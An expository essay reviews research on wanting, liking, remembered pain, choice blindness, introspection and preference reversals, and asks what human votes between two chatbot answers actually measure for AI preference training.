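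Berridge and Aldridge use the four kinds of utility to separate mistaken choices from irrational ones. People often choose something because they expect to enjoy it, and are then disappointed. In one experiment that Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin cite, people could not predict how their taste for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week of eating or hearing it repeatedly. Berridge and Aldridge count a choice based on a wrong prediction as rational, since the person acted on what they believed. They call a choice irrational only when decision utility exceeds predicted utility, meaning that the person pursues something more than they expect to like it. They propose that "wanting" can cause this.

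Part of Berridge and Aldridge's human evidence comes from patients with electrodes deep in the brain. In the 1960s, a young man known as B-19 repeatedly pressed the button that stimulated his electrode, and protested when the experimenters took it away. A later patient, a woman, stimulated herself at home all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She reported erotic feelings, but also anxiety and extreme thirst. Berridge and Aldridge conclude that the current produced "wanting" without "liking". B-19's case is less clear, because the original report listed "feelings of pleasure" among the effects, although it never quoted him as calling the sensation pleasant. Berridge and Aldridge find the records frustratingly sparse. They also leave open whether the current made patients expect pleasure from the next press. If it did, the patients were wrong about what they would enjoy, and the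 cases don't show anyone pursuing what they expected not to enjoy. A better example is someone with an addiction who expects little enjoyment but still feels a powerful urge.

### The cold-water experiment

People can also choose the worse of two experiences because they misremember them. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to hold a hand in painfully cold water twice, seven minutes apart. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial, with the other hand, began the same way, but the water then warmed to about 15°C over another 30 seconds, which most students found less unpleasant but still unpleasant. Half the students had the short trial first. The experimenters then told all the students that they would have to repeat one of the trials and could choose which.

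The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus another half a minute of pain, yet 22 of the 32 participants chose to repeat the long one. Most of the 32 also said, wrongly, that it had caused less discomfort overall. In a second run, without the dial the first group had used to report their discomfort, 24 of 37 participants also chose to repeat the long trial.

The experimenters explain this by the peak-end rule, on which people remember an episode roughly as the average of its most intense moment and its last one:

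remembered discomfort ≈ (peak + end) / 2

For 21 of the students, discomfort fell clearly as the water warmed, from an average of 8.5 at 60 seconds to 4.4 at the end, on a scale up to 14. If 8.5 was the peak, the rule predicts a remembered discomfort of about 6.5 for the long trial, compared with 8.5 for a trial that stopped at 60 seconds, when the peak and the end would both be 8.5. Seventeen of these 21 students chose the long trial. The other eleven students felt little or no relief from the warming, so the rule predicts no strong preference. Five of them chose the long trial and six chose the short one.

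The same pattern appears in medicine. Patients at a Toronto hospital rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy and later rated the total pain. The later ratings correlated 0.67 with the peak-end average but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). In a follow-up with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was only mildly uncomfortable, and those patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant.

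Memory can explain the students' choice without "wanting". Nothing pulled them towards the cold water, and they took their hands out as soon as they could. They compared two memories and chose the one they disliked less. A mismatch between what people choose and what they experience is therefore weak evidence of "wanting" unless we can rule out a misleading memory. It is also uncertain how far the peak-end rule applies to conversations with a chatbot. The students' episodes were short and wholly unpleasant, and all they could do was endure them. A conversation mixes pleasant and unpleasant moments, and the user helps to steer it.

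### Being denied a prize

Litt, Khan and Shiv (2010), in *Lusting while loathing*, tried to move wanting and liking in opposite directions. According to the researchers' business school (Stanford GSB, 2009), participants worked on puzzles for a prize. Those who failed to win it were willing to pay more for it than those who had won, but were also more likely to trade it away when they eventually got it. In a second experiment, people who missed an expected reward became more likely to choose a similar item but evaluated it less favourably. Wanting and liking diverged most in people who generally feel emotions less intensely.

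Gravano and Christenfeld report a related effect of competition. Women who had to beat others at anagrams to win a pair of speakers wanted the speakers more, but did not like them more, than women who did the anagrams without competing. The result was the same when the contest was to describe the best first date to a male judge.

These experiments show that healthy people can come to pursue something more while approving of it less, within an hour or so of ordinary frustration. They are weaker evidence about "wanting" and "liking" in Berridge's sense. People who have just lost may offer more money because they consciously want to undo the defeat, which is a cognitive desire. Trading the prize away is itself a choice, and may mean only that they wanted to win more than they wanted the object. Their poor evaluation of the similar item could be a judgement influenced by disappointment. None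 of these measures records pleasure while someone is using the item, as the taste test does with sugar.

### How often people choose what they think will make them happier

If people nearly always chose what they expected to enjoy most, their choices would be a good guide to predicted enjoyment. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested how often people do this. They surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a national telephone sample and students at Cornell University. Respondents imagined choices such as one between a job that pays $80,000 and allows seven and a half hours of sleep and a job that pays $140,000 and allows six. Most said which option they would choose and also which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied with life. The two answers matched 83 per cent of the time.

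How often the students' choices matched their predictions depended heavily on the decision. When they chose between a free apple and a free orange, only 5 per cent of those who expected a difference went against their own prediction. When they chose between a career that followed their interests and a more practical one, 35 per cent took the practical career while expecting the other to make them happier, and 3 per cent did the reverse. The user with the catering plan faces a choice much like the one between careers.

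Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other parts of life. Predicted happiness was the best single predictor of choice, and the other eleven added little to it across all the scenarios. They added a good deal for the career question, where happiness alone explained 24 per cent of the variation in choices and all twelve together explained 37 per cent. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, social status and family happiness accounted for most of what the eleven added overall. In *What Do People Want?* (2025), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues found that people place the highest value on concrete things such as their family's well-being, financial security and health.

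Cognitive desire differs from predicted enjoyment as well as from "wanting". In one scenario, students chose between a career with an easier life and one with more sacrifices that would bring impact and fame after death. Nobody can enjoy posthumous fame, but some students chose the second career even though they thought the easier one would make them happier. This choice would look irrational by Berridge and Aldridge's test, but they apply the test only to decisions that people make purely for pleasure. Only 7 per cent of the students said that any mismatch in their answers was a mistake, although 23 per cent thought they might regret one.

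The figure of 83 per cent rests on imaginary choices and predictions of happiness, which can be wrong. Asking one person both questions may also affect the answers, either by encouraging consistency or by drawing attention to the contrast. The share choosing an option differed from the share expecting more happiness from it by an average of 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and by 7.4 points when separate groups answered each.

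### Judging without wanting or enjoying

Suppose a tax lawyer works as a paid annotator and reads an answer about penalties for late tax returns. The answer is accurate and complete, and it warns about an exception most people miss. The lawyer judges it excellent and marks it as the better of two answers. They filed their own return months ago, so they have no use for the advice, and after forty such answers they get no pleasure from reading another.

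The lawyer clicks because they want to be paid, and perhaps to do the job well. These are desires about the task, and a vote for the other answer would satisfy them equally well if that answer were better. Some experts also take pleasure in good work, but the verdict doesn't depend on that pleasure, since the lawyer would give the same verdict when bored.

In the colonoscopy research, physicians rated how much discomfort each patient had felt, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the patients' own. The physicians hadn't felt the pain, but they shared the patients' bias of giving almost no weight to how long the procedure had lasted. In another experiment, people watched unpleasant film clips and then ranked them to help researchers spare future viewers as much unpleasantness as possible, and they also ignored the clips' length. An evaluative judgement can therefore be independent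 of the judge's own pleasure and still be wrong about someone else's.

### Approving of one's own choice

An evaluative judgement is about a thing, while reflective endorsement is about one's own want or choice. The user may judge the cautious answer about savings to be better advice and still want the encouraging one. After some thought, they might see that want as a way of avoiding the problem, or decide that they already know the risks and would benefit from some courage. They would endorse the want only in the second case.

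Benjamin and colleagues came close to measuring reflective endorsement when they asked many of their respondents which option they would want themselves to choose. The answer differed from their actual choice in 28 per cent of cases. People may have been thinking of temptations they expected to give in to, or of what others would approve of. The question didn't fully measure reflective endorsement, because respondents had no new information and no time to reconsider.

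In the cold-water experiment, more information might have changed the students' minds. When people see imaginary records of a long and a short trial side by side, they almost always choose the one with less pain. One student, after comparing the lengths of the two trials, muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." The experimenters call the choice a mistake. Philosophers have asked whether someone acting for another person should respect such a preference anyway. *The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain* (Beardman, 2000) discusses John Broome's view that it is wrong to add pain in order to give someone the ending they prefer.

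### The seven states compared

Cognitive desire and reflective endorsement are conscious by definition, but there is evidence that people can "want" something without feeling anything. Berridge describes people addicted to cocaine who worked for infusions of the drug, and chose them over salt water, at doses too low for them to notice any effect. He also describes thirsty volunteers who saw happy or angry faces too briefly to be aware of them. Their reported mood did not change, but they drank more of a fruit drink and offered more money for it after happy faces, and drank and offered less after angry ones. Berridge takes this as an unconscious emotional reaction. Since drinking and offering money are forms of pursuit, the result supports unconscious "wanting" more directly than unconscious "liking".

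"Liking" can also occur on its own, and Berridge writes elsewhere that it is then only a feeling-like reaction to something, with no object of desire. The table leaves out decision utility because it is the weight an option has in a choice, and any of these states can contribute to that weight.

| State | Definition | When it occurs | Can it be unconscious? | A case without the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
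| "Wanting" | The pull of a reward or its cue on attention and action | Before and during pursuit, often in bursts when a cue appears | Yes | A person with an addiction feels an urge at a street corner, though they wish to stop and expect no pleasure |
| "Liking" | The pleasure reaction to a reward as one receives it | During the experience | Probably, though some researchers hold that emotion is always conscious | A pleasant smell drifts past and is gone before the person forms any wish for more |
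| Cognitive desire | A conscious wish for a goal, based on beliefs about what it will bring | Before the outcome, while the person has the goal in mind | No | Someone calmly wishes for fame after death, which they can never enjoy and which they think is vain |
| Predicted enjoyment | A belief about how much one will enjoy something | Before the experience | Sometimes, when it rests on a learned association | Someone who has just eaten expects that an unfamiliar dessert would taste good, but has no wish for it |
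| Remembered enjoyment | A later impression of how pleasant an experience was overall | After the experience | Sometimes, when it guides approach or avoidance without a clear memory | An adult recalls loving a childhood sweet, but no longer wants it or expects to like it |
| Evaluative judgement | A verdict that something is good by some standard | Usually after examining the thing | The verdict is conscious, but the influences on it may not be | A tax lawyer marks an answer as excellent, with no use for it and no pleasure in it |
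| Reflective endorsement | Approval of one's own want or choice after informed thought | After thinking about the want or choice | No | Someone looks back and approves of having kept a promise to attend a dull, badly argued lecture |

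## How well people can report what they want and enjoy

To find out which of these states led to a vote, a developer could ask the user. The user who chose the encouraging answer about resigning might report a feeling ("reading it was a relief"), explain the choice ("I chose it because it offers to draft the letter") or make a forecast ("I'll be glad of this in six months"). A person can be right about any one of these and wrong about the others. Experiments have cast the most doubt on people's explanations of their choices. People usually forecast the direction of a feeling correctly but exaggerate how strong it will be and how long it will last. Reports of present feeling have held up best, partly because researchers have little to check them against.

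### Explaining a choice

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe posing as consumer researchers and asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked directly.

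Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, not by remembering how they made it. In another experiment, which supports this more directly, they gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted that it would have much the same effect. Both groups seem to have relied on a shared theory of what makes writing moving.

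People can also get cause and effect backwards when they explain their feelings. In a third experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most who saw the warm version found his accent, mannerisms and appearance attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group denied that disliking him had affected these ratings and said that these traits had made them dislike him. Similarly, a chatbot's warm tone could raise a rater's opinion of its advice, while the rater sincerely believes that they like the chatbot because its advice is good.

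Nisbett and Wilson picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in general. They also accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. On their theory, people explain a choice correctly whenever the real influence is easy to notice and sounds like a plausible reason.

### When people do know why they chose

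The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), argue that many experiments of this kind test awareness badly. A good test has to be reliable, come soon after the decision and be sensitive enough to detect knowledge the person isn't confident about. It also has to cover whatever drove the choice, and the question about position may not have. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that shoppers look from left to right and hold off choosing the early items. Suppose a shopper's rule is to prefer the latest pair unless an earlier one was better. Position then matters only because it determines which pair comes last, so a shopper who denies having chosen by position is right about their own reasoning, though still wrong to think the chosen pair was better than the others.

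*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) draws a similar distinction, arguing that sceptics confuse the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. This defends introspection but limits what it can tell us. A developer who wants to know whether tone influenced a vote is asking about a cause, so on this account the voter's introspection is not the proper way to find out.

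*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that people can explain their choices accurately. In two studies, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, which differed on nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices and calculated how well they correlated with each person's reported weights, with 1 being a perfect match. The correlation averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in the other. In a third study, which used films instead of homes, it averaged 0.57.

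Participants might have worked out their weights afterwards by looking back over their own choices. To check, Morris and colleagues showed those choices to other people and paid them to estimate the weights accurately. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the choosers' own. So the choosers probably knew something about their decisions that others couldn't infer from their choices. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the choosers' correlation for homes, and the scientists' average guess of 0.44 was too low.

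Participants were less accurate about how they had chosen, such as whether they had weighed every attribute or used a shortcut like considering only one. Between 35 and 47 per cent described their method fully correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance. Accuracy varied widely between people, and those who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than the rest.

These findings are consistent with the stockings experiment because they concern a different kind of influence. Morris and colleagues listed the attributes on the screen and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nobody had told the shoppers to watch for the effect of position, and few people would count it as a reason. Familiarity is a similar influence. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* notes that people like things more when they have encountered them before, but typically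 don't report this as a reason. The paper suggests training people to attend to their own decisions and then testing whether they start to report such influences. A paid annotator comparing two AI answers faces both kinds of influence. They can probably say roughly how they weighed accuracy against completeness if the guidelines name both, but they are less likely to know how much their vote depended on which answer came first.

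### Defending a choice one did not make

The stockings experiment shows that a group of people gave wrong explanations, but not which individuals did. *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify them. The experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. After some of the choices, he handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

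Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time. Including those they reported only in interviews afterwards, the total was no more than 26 per cent. They noticed swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. The researchers called this failure "choice blindness".

Participants explained the swapped choices as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones. One man said he liked earrings, although he had rejected the woman wearing them. About 13 per cent of the explanations referred to a feature that only the rejected face had, which couldn't have been the reason for the choice. About 11 per cent described the face the participant had actually chosen, as when one said "because she was smiling" about a woman who looked solemn. Most of the rest were too vague to assign to either face.

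Explaining or rating a swapped choice may also change the preference. In a computer version with 20 students, participants reported 12 per cent of the swaps, but in a later memory test they still identified their original choice for 76 per cent of the swapped pairs. In another version, 20 students rated both faces for attractiveness straight after choosing, starting with the one the screen presented as their choice. Seeing both faces again raised detection to 39 per cent. But when students missed the swap, they later remembered their original choice only 33 per cent of the time, and mostly remembered choosing the face they had rejected.

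### Swapped AI answers

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied this method to AI feedback. Fifty paid participants, recruited online, each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and chose the better one in each pair. The pairs came from a public dataset that Anthropic had used to study RLHF. For ten of the pairs, participants then justified their choice in writing on a page that showed only one answer. In four of those ten, it was the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice.

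Participants objected to 9 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant had chosen an answer that correctly linked the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

The sample is small, and the 200 swaps came from only 50 people, so the true rate is less certain than if each swap had involved a different person. Participants also could no longer see the two answers side by side, which made the swaps hard to catch. In the face experiments, seeing both options again more than tripled detection. Many of the choices may also have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. People can easily forget which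 of two similar answers they slightly preferred.

Wu's coding was also strict. AI raters read each justification and counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said they hadn't selected that answer. They counted participants who only criticised the answer as not having noticed.

Participants voted before the swap, which did not alter their votes, so the 91 per cent figure is not an error rate for preference data. In ordinary labelling nobody swaps the answers, and the recorded choice is the one the person made. Wu's separate experiments, which reverse the labels themselves, concern what a reward model learns from wrong votes. The human experiment shows that people will write a fluent, specific explanation of why an answer is better, even if they turned that answer down a moment earlier. Such an explanation is therefore poor evidence that the writer chose the answer for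 that reason.

### Noticing without saying so

People who don't mention that their choice was swapped may still have noticed. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) asked 41 participants to choose between colour photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps when they happened. After the researchers explained the trick, participants correctly identified 83 per cent of the swaps they had not mentioned.

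Ten participants had never objected to a swapped picture, yet on average they identified almost seven of their eight swaps. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Other participants thought they had pressed the wrong key. Grassi and colleagues also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened when a swapped picture appeared, even on trials where the participant said nothing.

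The evidence for silent noticing was weaker with black-and-white faces, which the original experiment had used. The 23 people in that test later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. Their pupils still widened, but that doesn't show that they could have said what was wrong. In a Singapore study that also used faces, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, the 32 participants reported 17 per cent of the swaps immediately, but three-quarters of the participants had reported some manipulation by the time the researchers had asked whether they had noticed any problems.

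Wu's results show the same pattern. When answers to a later questionnaire are included, 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected described the trick afterwards. Some people who take paid tasks may also prefer not to complain. So 91 per cent is better read as an upper limit on real choice blindness in this task. Silent noticing doesn't make people's written reasons more trustworthy, because eight of the ten silent participants in Grassi and colleagues' first experiment said they had given reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen.

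People may catch more swaps with the right kind of help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment, but had an expert interviewer help participants describe some of their choices in detail. With this help, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues agree that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but conclude that they can become aware of the process by deliberately attending to it. A simpler explanation could be that describing a choice at length is likely to help people remember the chosen face. Either way, annotators who write quick justifications between comparisons don't get this help.

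### Motives that people do not notice

In the experiments so far, people knew, or thought they knew, what they had chosen, but were wrong about why. Some drug users have been wrong about which option they were choosing. The cocaine users who worked for doses too low to notice could press one button for the drug or another for salt water, and they said both delivered only placebo. According to Robinson and Berridge, Marian Fischman reported that these users often insisted they had tried both buttons equally, although records showed they had pressed the cocaine button more.

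Lamb and colleagues (1991) found the same with morphine. Opioid users worked for a very low dose that they described as placebo, but did not work for a real placebo. Robinson and Berridge interpret both results as "wanting" without any conscious desire for the drug. The drug may instead have strengthened a habit through some effect too small to feel. On either interpretation, asking these people what they were drawn to would have produced the wrong answer.

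In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) used hidden faces and a fruit drink to look for a similar effect in people without an addiction. They asked 39 students to judge whether faces on a screen were male or female. Before each one, a happy, neutral or angry face appeared for 16 milliseconds. When the researchers later tested whether the students could pick out the hidden faces, the students were right 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

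The students then poured themselves the drink. The researchers estimate that very thirsty students drank about 46 millilitres after happy faces and 12 after angry ones. The faces had no reliable effect on students who weren't thirsty. Reported mood stayed the same even when students rated it immediately.

In a second experiment, 29 students took a single sip and rated the drink. The faces affected the price that thirsty students offered for it, but only if they rated it straight away. The faces also affected how much more the students wanted to drink, but not how delicious they said it was, which fits the separation between wanting and liking that Berridge found in rats. Both samples were small, though, and the faces had no significant effect in a second round of the first experiment, which used faces of the opposite expression.

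Nobody has run such an experiment with chatbot answers. If something similar happens, a friendly phrase or a familiar layout could make a user more likely to continue a conversation without improving their mood or their opinion of the answer. A satisfaction survey would not detect this effect.

### Reporting a present feeling

Winkielman and colleagues' conclusion depends on the students having reported their mood accurately. If people often misreport how they feel, the students' moods may have changed without their ratings showing it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) that people often misjudge their current experience, even when they attend to it carefully and sincerely.

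In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, his wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He sincerely looks inward and finds no anger, but she can judge his mood from his face more accurately than he can by introspection. Another example is vision. Most people believe they see a wide area in sharp detail, until they fix their eyes on one point and try to identify a playing card held off to the side. He also notes that thoughtful people disagree about whether thinking has a feel of its own, apart from any accompanying images or inner speech. Unless their minds differ in some basic way, at least one side is wrong about its own everyday experience.

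Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, reply that sceptics and defenders may not contradict each other, because they have different ideas of what counts as knowledge and of what introspection should deliver. Most of Schwitzgebel's examples concern the finer character of an experience, or a mild emotion that the person has some reason to deny, so they are weaker evidence against plain reports of strong feelings, such as pain from cold water. A user can probably say whether reading the encouraging answer was pleasant. But the doubts about explanations also apply to a user's account of how much of the pleasure came from the praise and how much from the offer to draft the letter, because that is a question about causes.

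An accurate report of feelings could also be incomplete. Berridge and Winkielman argue in *What is an unconscious emotion* (2003) that "liking" can occur without being felt. If so, a user could truthfully report no pleasure while a "liking" reaction was taking place.

### Predicting a future feeling

Research on affective forecasting compares how people expect to feel after an event with how they, or others like them, actually feel. In a 1998 study, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked university lecturers to predict how happy they would be in the years after being granted or refused a permanent post. The lecturers expected to be much happier if they got the post. But former lecturers who had been refused one within the previous five years were about as happy as those who had been granted one in the same period.

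Many later studies found similar exaggeration, which Wilson and Gilbert call the impact bias. They say it happens mainly because people picture the event and forget what else will be going on in their lives, and because people underestimate how well they will explain away or adapt to a disappointment. Both tendencies could affect the user with the catering plan, who may imagine the relief of resigning more vividly than the ordinary weeks that will follow.

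Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of the bias in people's forecasts of their feelings comes from the wording of the questions. Many people asked how they will feel after an event take this to mean how they will feel about the event. If researchers later ask how they feel in general, the two answers concern different things, and the forecast looks exaggerated. Levine's group found forecasts to be considerably more accurate when both questions were about the event. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the bias also appears in studies without this ambiguity. The dispute is about forecasts of how strong and lasting feelings will be, and neither side claims that people can't tell pleasant events from unpleasant ones in advance.

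When someone is choosing between two pieces of advice, the size of a future feeling can matter as much as whether it is good or bad. They may be right that leaving a job will bring relief and that running out of money will bring distress, but to weigh the two, they also need to know how long each feeling will last.

### What a wrong explanation means for a vote

This evidence doesn't show that the votes are wrong. The shoppers gave bad reasons, but the stockings were identical, so none of them chose a worse pair. Similarly, an annotator may correctly vote for the more accurate of two answers because its accuracy made it easy to follow, then mistakenly write that they liked its friendly tone. An annotator may also pick an answer for its tone, then justify the choice with a real detail that played no part in it. Someone checking that reason would find that it accurately describes the answer,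 but couldn't tell from it that tone decided the vote.

This limits what a developer can infer from the vote, because a stated reason can't settle whether a person chose the encouraging answer out of relief, because they wanted the letter or because they thought the answer was better advice. Nisbett and Wilson identified influences more reliably by changing one feature, showing the versions to different people and comparing the responses. A developer could give some users a warm version of advice about savings and others a blunt version of the same advice. The difference in their votes would measure the effect of tone across the group, but it wouldn't show why any particular user voted as they did.

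## What pairwise comparisons measure

People often can't explain why they preferred one answer to another, but the conditions of the comparison make some explanations more likely than others. A rat that chooses between two levers gets the food it chose. A paid annotator who compares two answers about resigning from a job gets the same fee for either vote, and isn't the person thinking of resigning. The annotator's vote therefore most likely comes from a judgement about which answer is better.

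### Judging for someone else

"Wanting" makes people pursue a reward. An annotator's vote doesn't get them such a reward, because they have usually read both answers before voting, and choosing one doesn't give them more of it.

"Liking" is harder to rule out, because annotators read the answers and may enjoy one. But their guidelines require them to judge which answer is better, and NVIDIA's annotators had to mark down an answer in the wrong language even if it was charming. An annotator could enjoy an answer that encourages the user to resign and still vote for one that warns about savings. If careful annotators follow the guidelines whenever these conflict with what they enjoy, their votes are a poor measure of enjoyment.

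This argument assumes that annotators keep their own reactions out of the verdict, but the instructions don't always ask them to. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) told annotators to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness "in addition to their subjective judgment". The researchers later asked for explanations of a few votes, and annotators who had compared one pair said they favoured the denser answer and found the other dull, which describes their experience of reading it. Annotators may also judge what would help a stranger by imagining themselves in the stranger's place, and then they use their own pleasure or irritation as part of the evidence.

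Enjoyment can influence a vote even when the vote is meant to measure quality. This influence probably matters most when the criteria don't determine which answer is better, as with two competent answers that differ mainly in warmth.

### Voting on answers to one's own questions

Volunteers on the Arena leaderboard type their own prompts and vote without detailed guidelines, so much of the argument about paid annotators doesn't apply to them. The user with the catering plan could enter the real plan, feel relieved by one answer and vote for it immediately.

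A vote between two answers differs from an ordinary choice because the voter keeps both. They could vote for the cautious answer and act on the encouraging one. They also vote after reading, so the vote is more likely to reflect a judgement or the memory of a pleasant read than any desire they felt beforehand. If a chatbot showed two answers and continued the conversation from the chosen one, the choice would be a better sign of what the user wanted, because they would get more of what they chose.

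Some Arena voters can try out what they asked for before they vote. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,858 votes from Code Arena, where people ask two unnamed models to build a website and vote for the site they prefer. The researchers kept only votes from people who had spent between one and ten minutes using the sites. Someone who had asked for a game could judge it by playing it. But the researchers point out that a site can look better and still be broken, so they used a separate dataset to test whether features worked.

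They also tested how well AI judges could predict the votes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the voters 65.6 per cent of the time when it saw only the code, 67.6 per cent when it also saw a screenshot, and 69.1 per cent with a record of an AI agent using the site as well. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, did no better with the extra evidence. Gemini's results suggest that voters respond to how a site looks and behaves, but most of its advantage over guessing came from the code alone. Nearly a third of the votes went against its prediction, and the percentages don't show whether the cause was personal taste, close calls or careless voting.

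### Quick choices between foods

Appetite researchers have used choices between two pictures to measure wanting, which seems to conflict with the argument that an annotator's choice measures a judgement. The best-known version of this task is now called the Leeds Food Preference Questionnaire. In *The role of implicit wanting in relation to explicit liking and wanting* (2008), Finlayson, King and Blundell report results from 63 people who did the task before and after eating pizza until they were comfortably full. Participants rated 20 foods one at a time for how pleasant a mouthful would be and how much they wanted some. They also made 150 choices between two foods, each time picking the one they "most want to eat now".

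An earlier version of the task counted how often people chose each kind of food. Finlayson and colleagues realised that this count was ambiguous. Someone who wants neither food still has to pick one, and someone who picks cake more often after eating pizza may want cake more or savoury food less. So the researchers also timed the choices and took a faster choice as a sign of stronger implicit wanting, which the person may not be aware of.

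After the pizza, both kinds of rating fell for every type of food, most of all for savoury food. People became faster at choosing sweet food. The changes in speed were unrelated to the changes in ratings, which the researchers took as evidence of two separate processes. How often people chose sweet food correlated with both the ratings (0.40 to 0.56) and reaction time (−0.31), so the choice seemed to combine several states.

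Everyone did the task hungry first and full second, so practice could have made them faster, although practice alone doesn't explain why choices of sweet food sped up most. *Assessing the Overlap Between Three Measures of Food Reward* (Arumäe, Kreegipuu and Vainik, 2019) avoided this problem by testing 39 women on separate days, once after fasting and once after breakfast, in random order. Their choices took 1,208 milliseconds on average when they were hungry and 1,211 when they had eaten. Reaction times were also unrelated to the women's ratings of wanting and liking, and to how hard they squeezed a handle to show how much they wanted a food. The two ratings correlated at 0.92, so the women gave almost the same answer to both questions.

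In *You say it's liking, I say it's wanting*, Havermans (2011) makes a more basic objection. To show that one task measures "wanting" and another measures "liking", researchers need a situation in which theory predicts that one will change without the other. A difference between two scores isn't enough, since two imperfect measures of one state can also differ. Sensitization is such a situation, because it increases "wanting" without increasing "liking". But Havermans found no data suggesting that overeating sensitizes people, and concluded that without sensitization nobody can tell which of the two a food task reflects.

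In their reply, Finlayson and Dalton (2012) call this a selective, though timely, reading of the research. Some later evidence supports them. *Explicit wanting and liking for palatable snacks are differentially affected* reports that ratings of wanting and liking for eight snacks responded differently to a change in people's physical state. Participants sniffed the real snacks before rating how much they wanted them, whereas the Leeds task uses only pictures.

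Another group used paired choices to measure "liking" instead of "wanting". In *Eating what you like induces a stronger decrease of 'wanting' to eat* (2009), the researchers measured "liking" by asking 73 people which of two items they preferred, and "wanting" by having them work to earn items.

The questions were different, though. "Which do you most want to eat now?" asks about the person's current state. "Which do you prefer?" doesn't specify a standard, and "Which answer is better?" asks for a verdict. An annotator comparing the two answers about resigning might choose the encouraging one if asked which they enjoyed more, and the cautious one if asked which gives this user better advice. Both replies would be sincere, but a dataset that recorded only the chosen answer would make them look contradictory. Careful wording helps, but the correlation of 0.92 shows that people can treat differently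 worded questions as the same.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The form of the response can also change the result. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), people chose between pairs of bets and later put a price on each bet. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of winning, and the other offered a larger prize. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

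One student whom Lichtenstein interviewed had seen these two bets:

- Bet A: 11 chances in 36 to win 1,600 points, and 25 in 36 to lose 150
- Bet B: 35 chances in 36 to win 400 points, and 1 in 36 to lose 100

The two bets have almost the same average result, which is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. For A this is (11 × 1,600 − 25 × 150) / 36, or about 385 points. For B it is (35 × 400 − 100) / 36, or about 386. The student chose B all three times, but priced A higher each time, at 500, 650 and 550 points compared with 400 for B.

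Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it for the risk. If they lower it too little, a bet with a large prize gets too high a price. The student's prices fit this account, since 400 is the full prize for B and all three prices for A are well above its average result. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the size of the prize has less influence on it. In a later study, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

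If the student had a fixed value for each bet, both methods should have put the same bet first. Psychologists therefore describe many preferences as constructed, meaning that people form them while answering, from whatever stands out at the time. A constructed preference can still contain information. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who prefers A to B in three-quarters of the contexts in which they see the pair. This is a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on.

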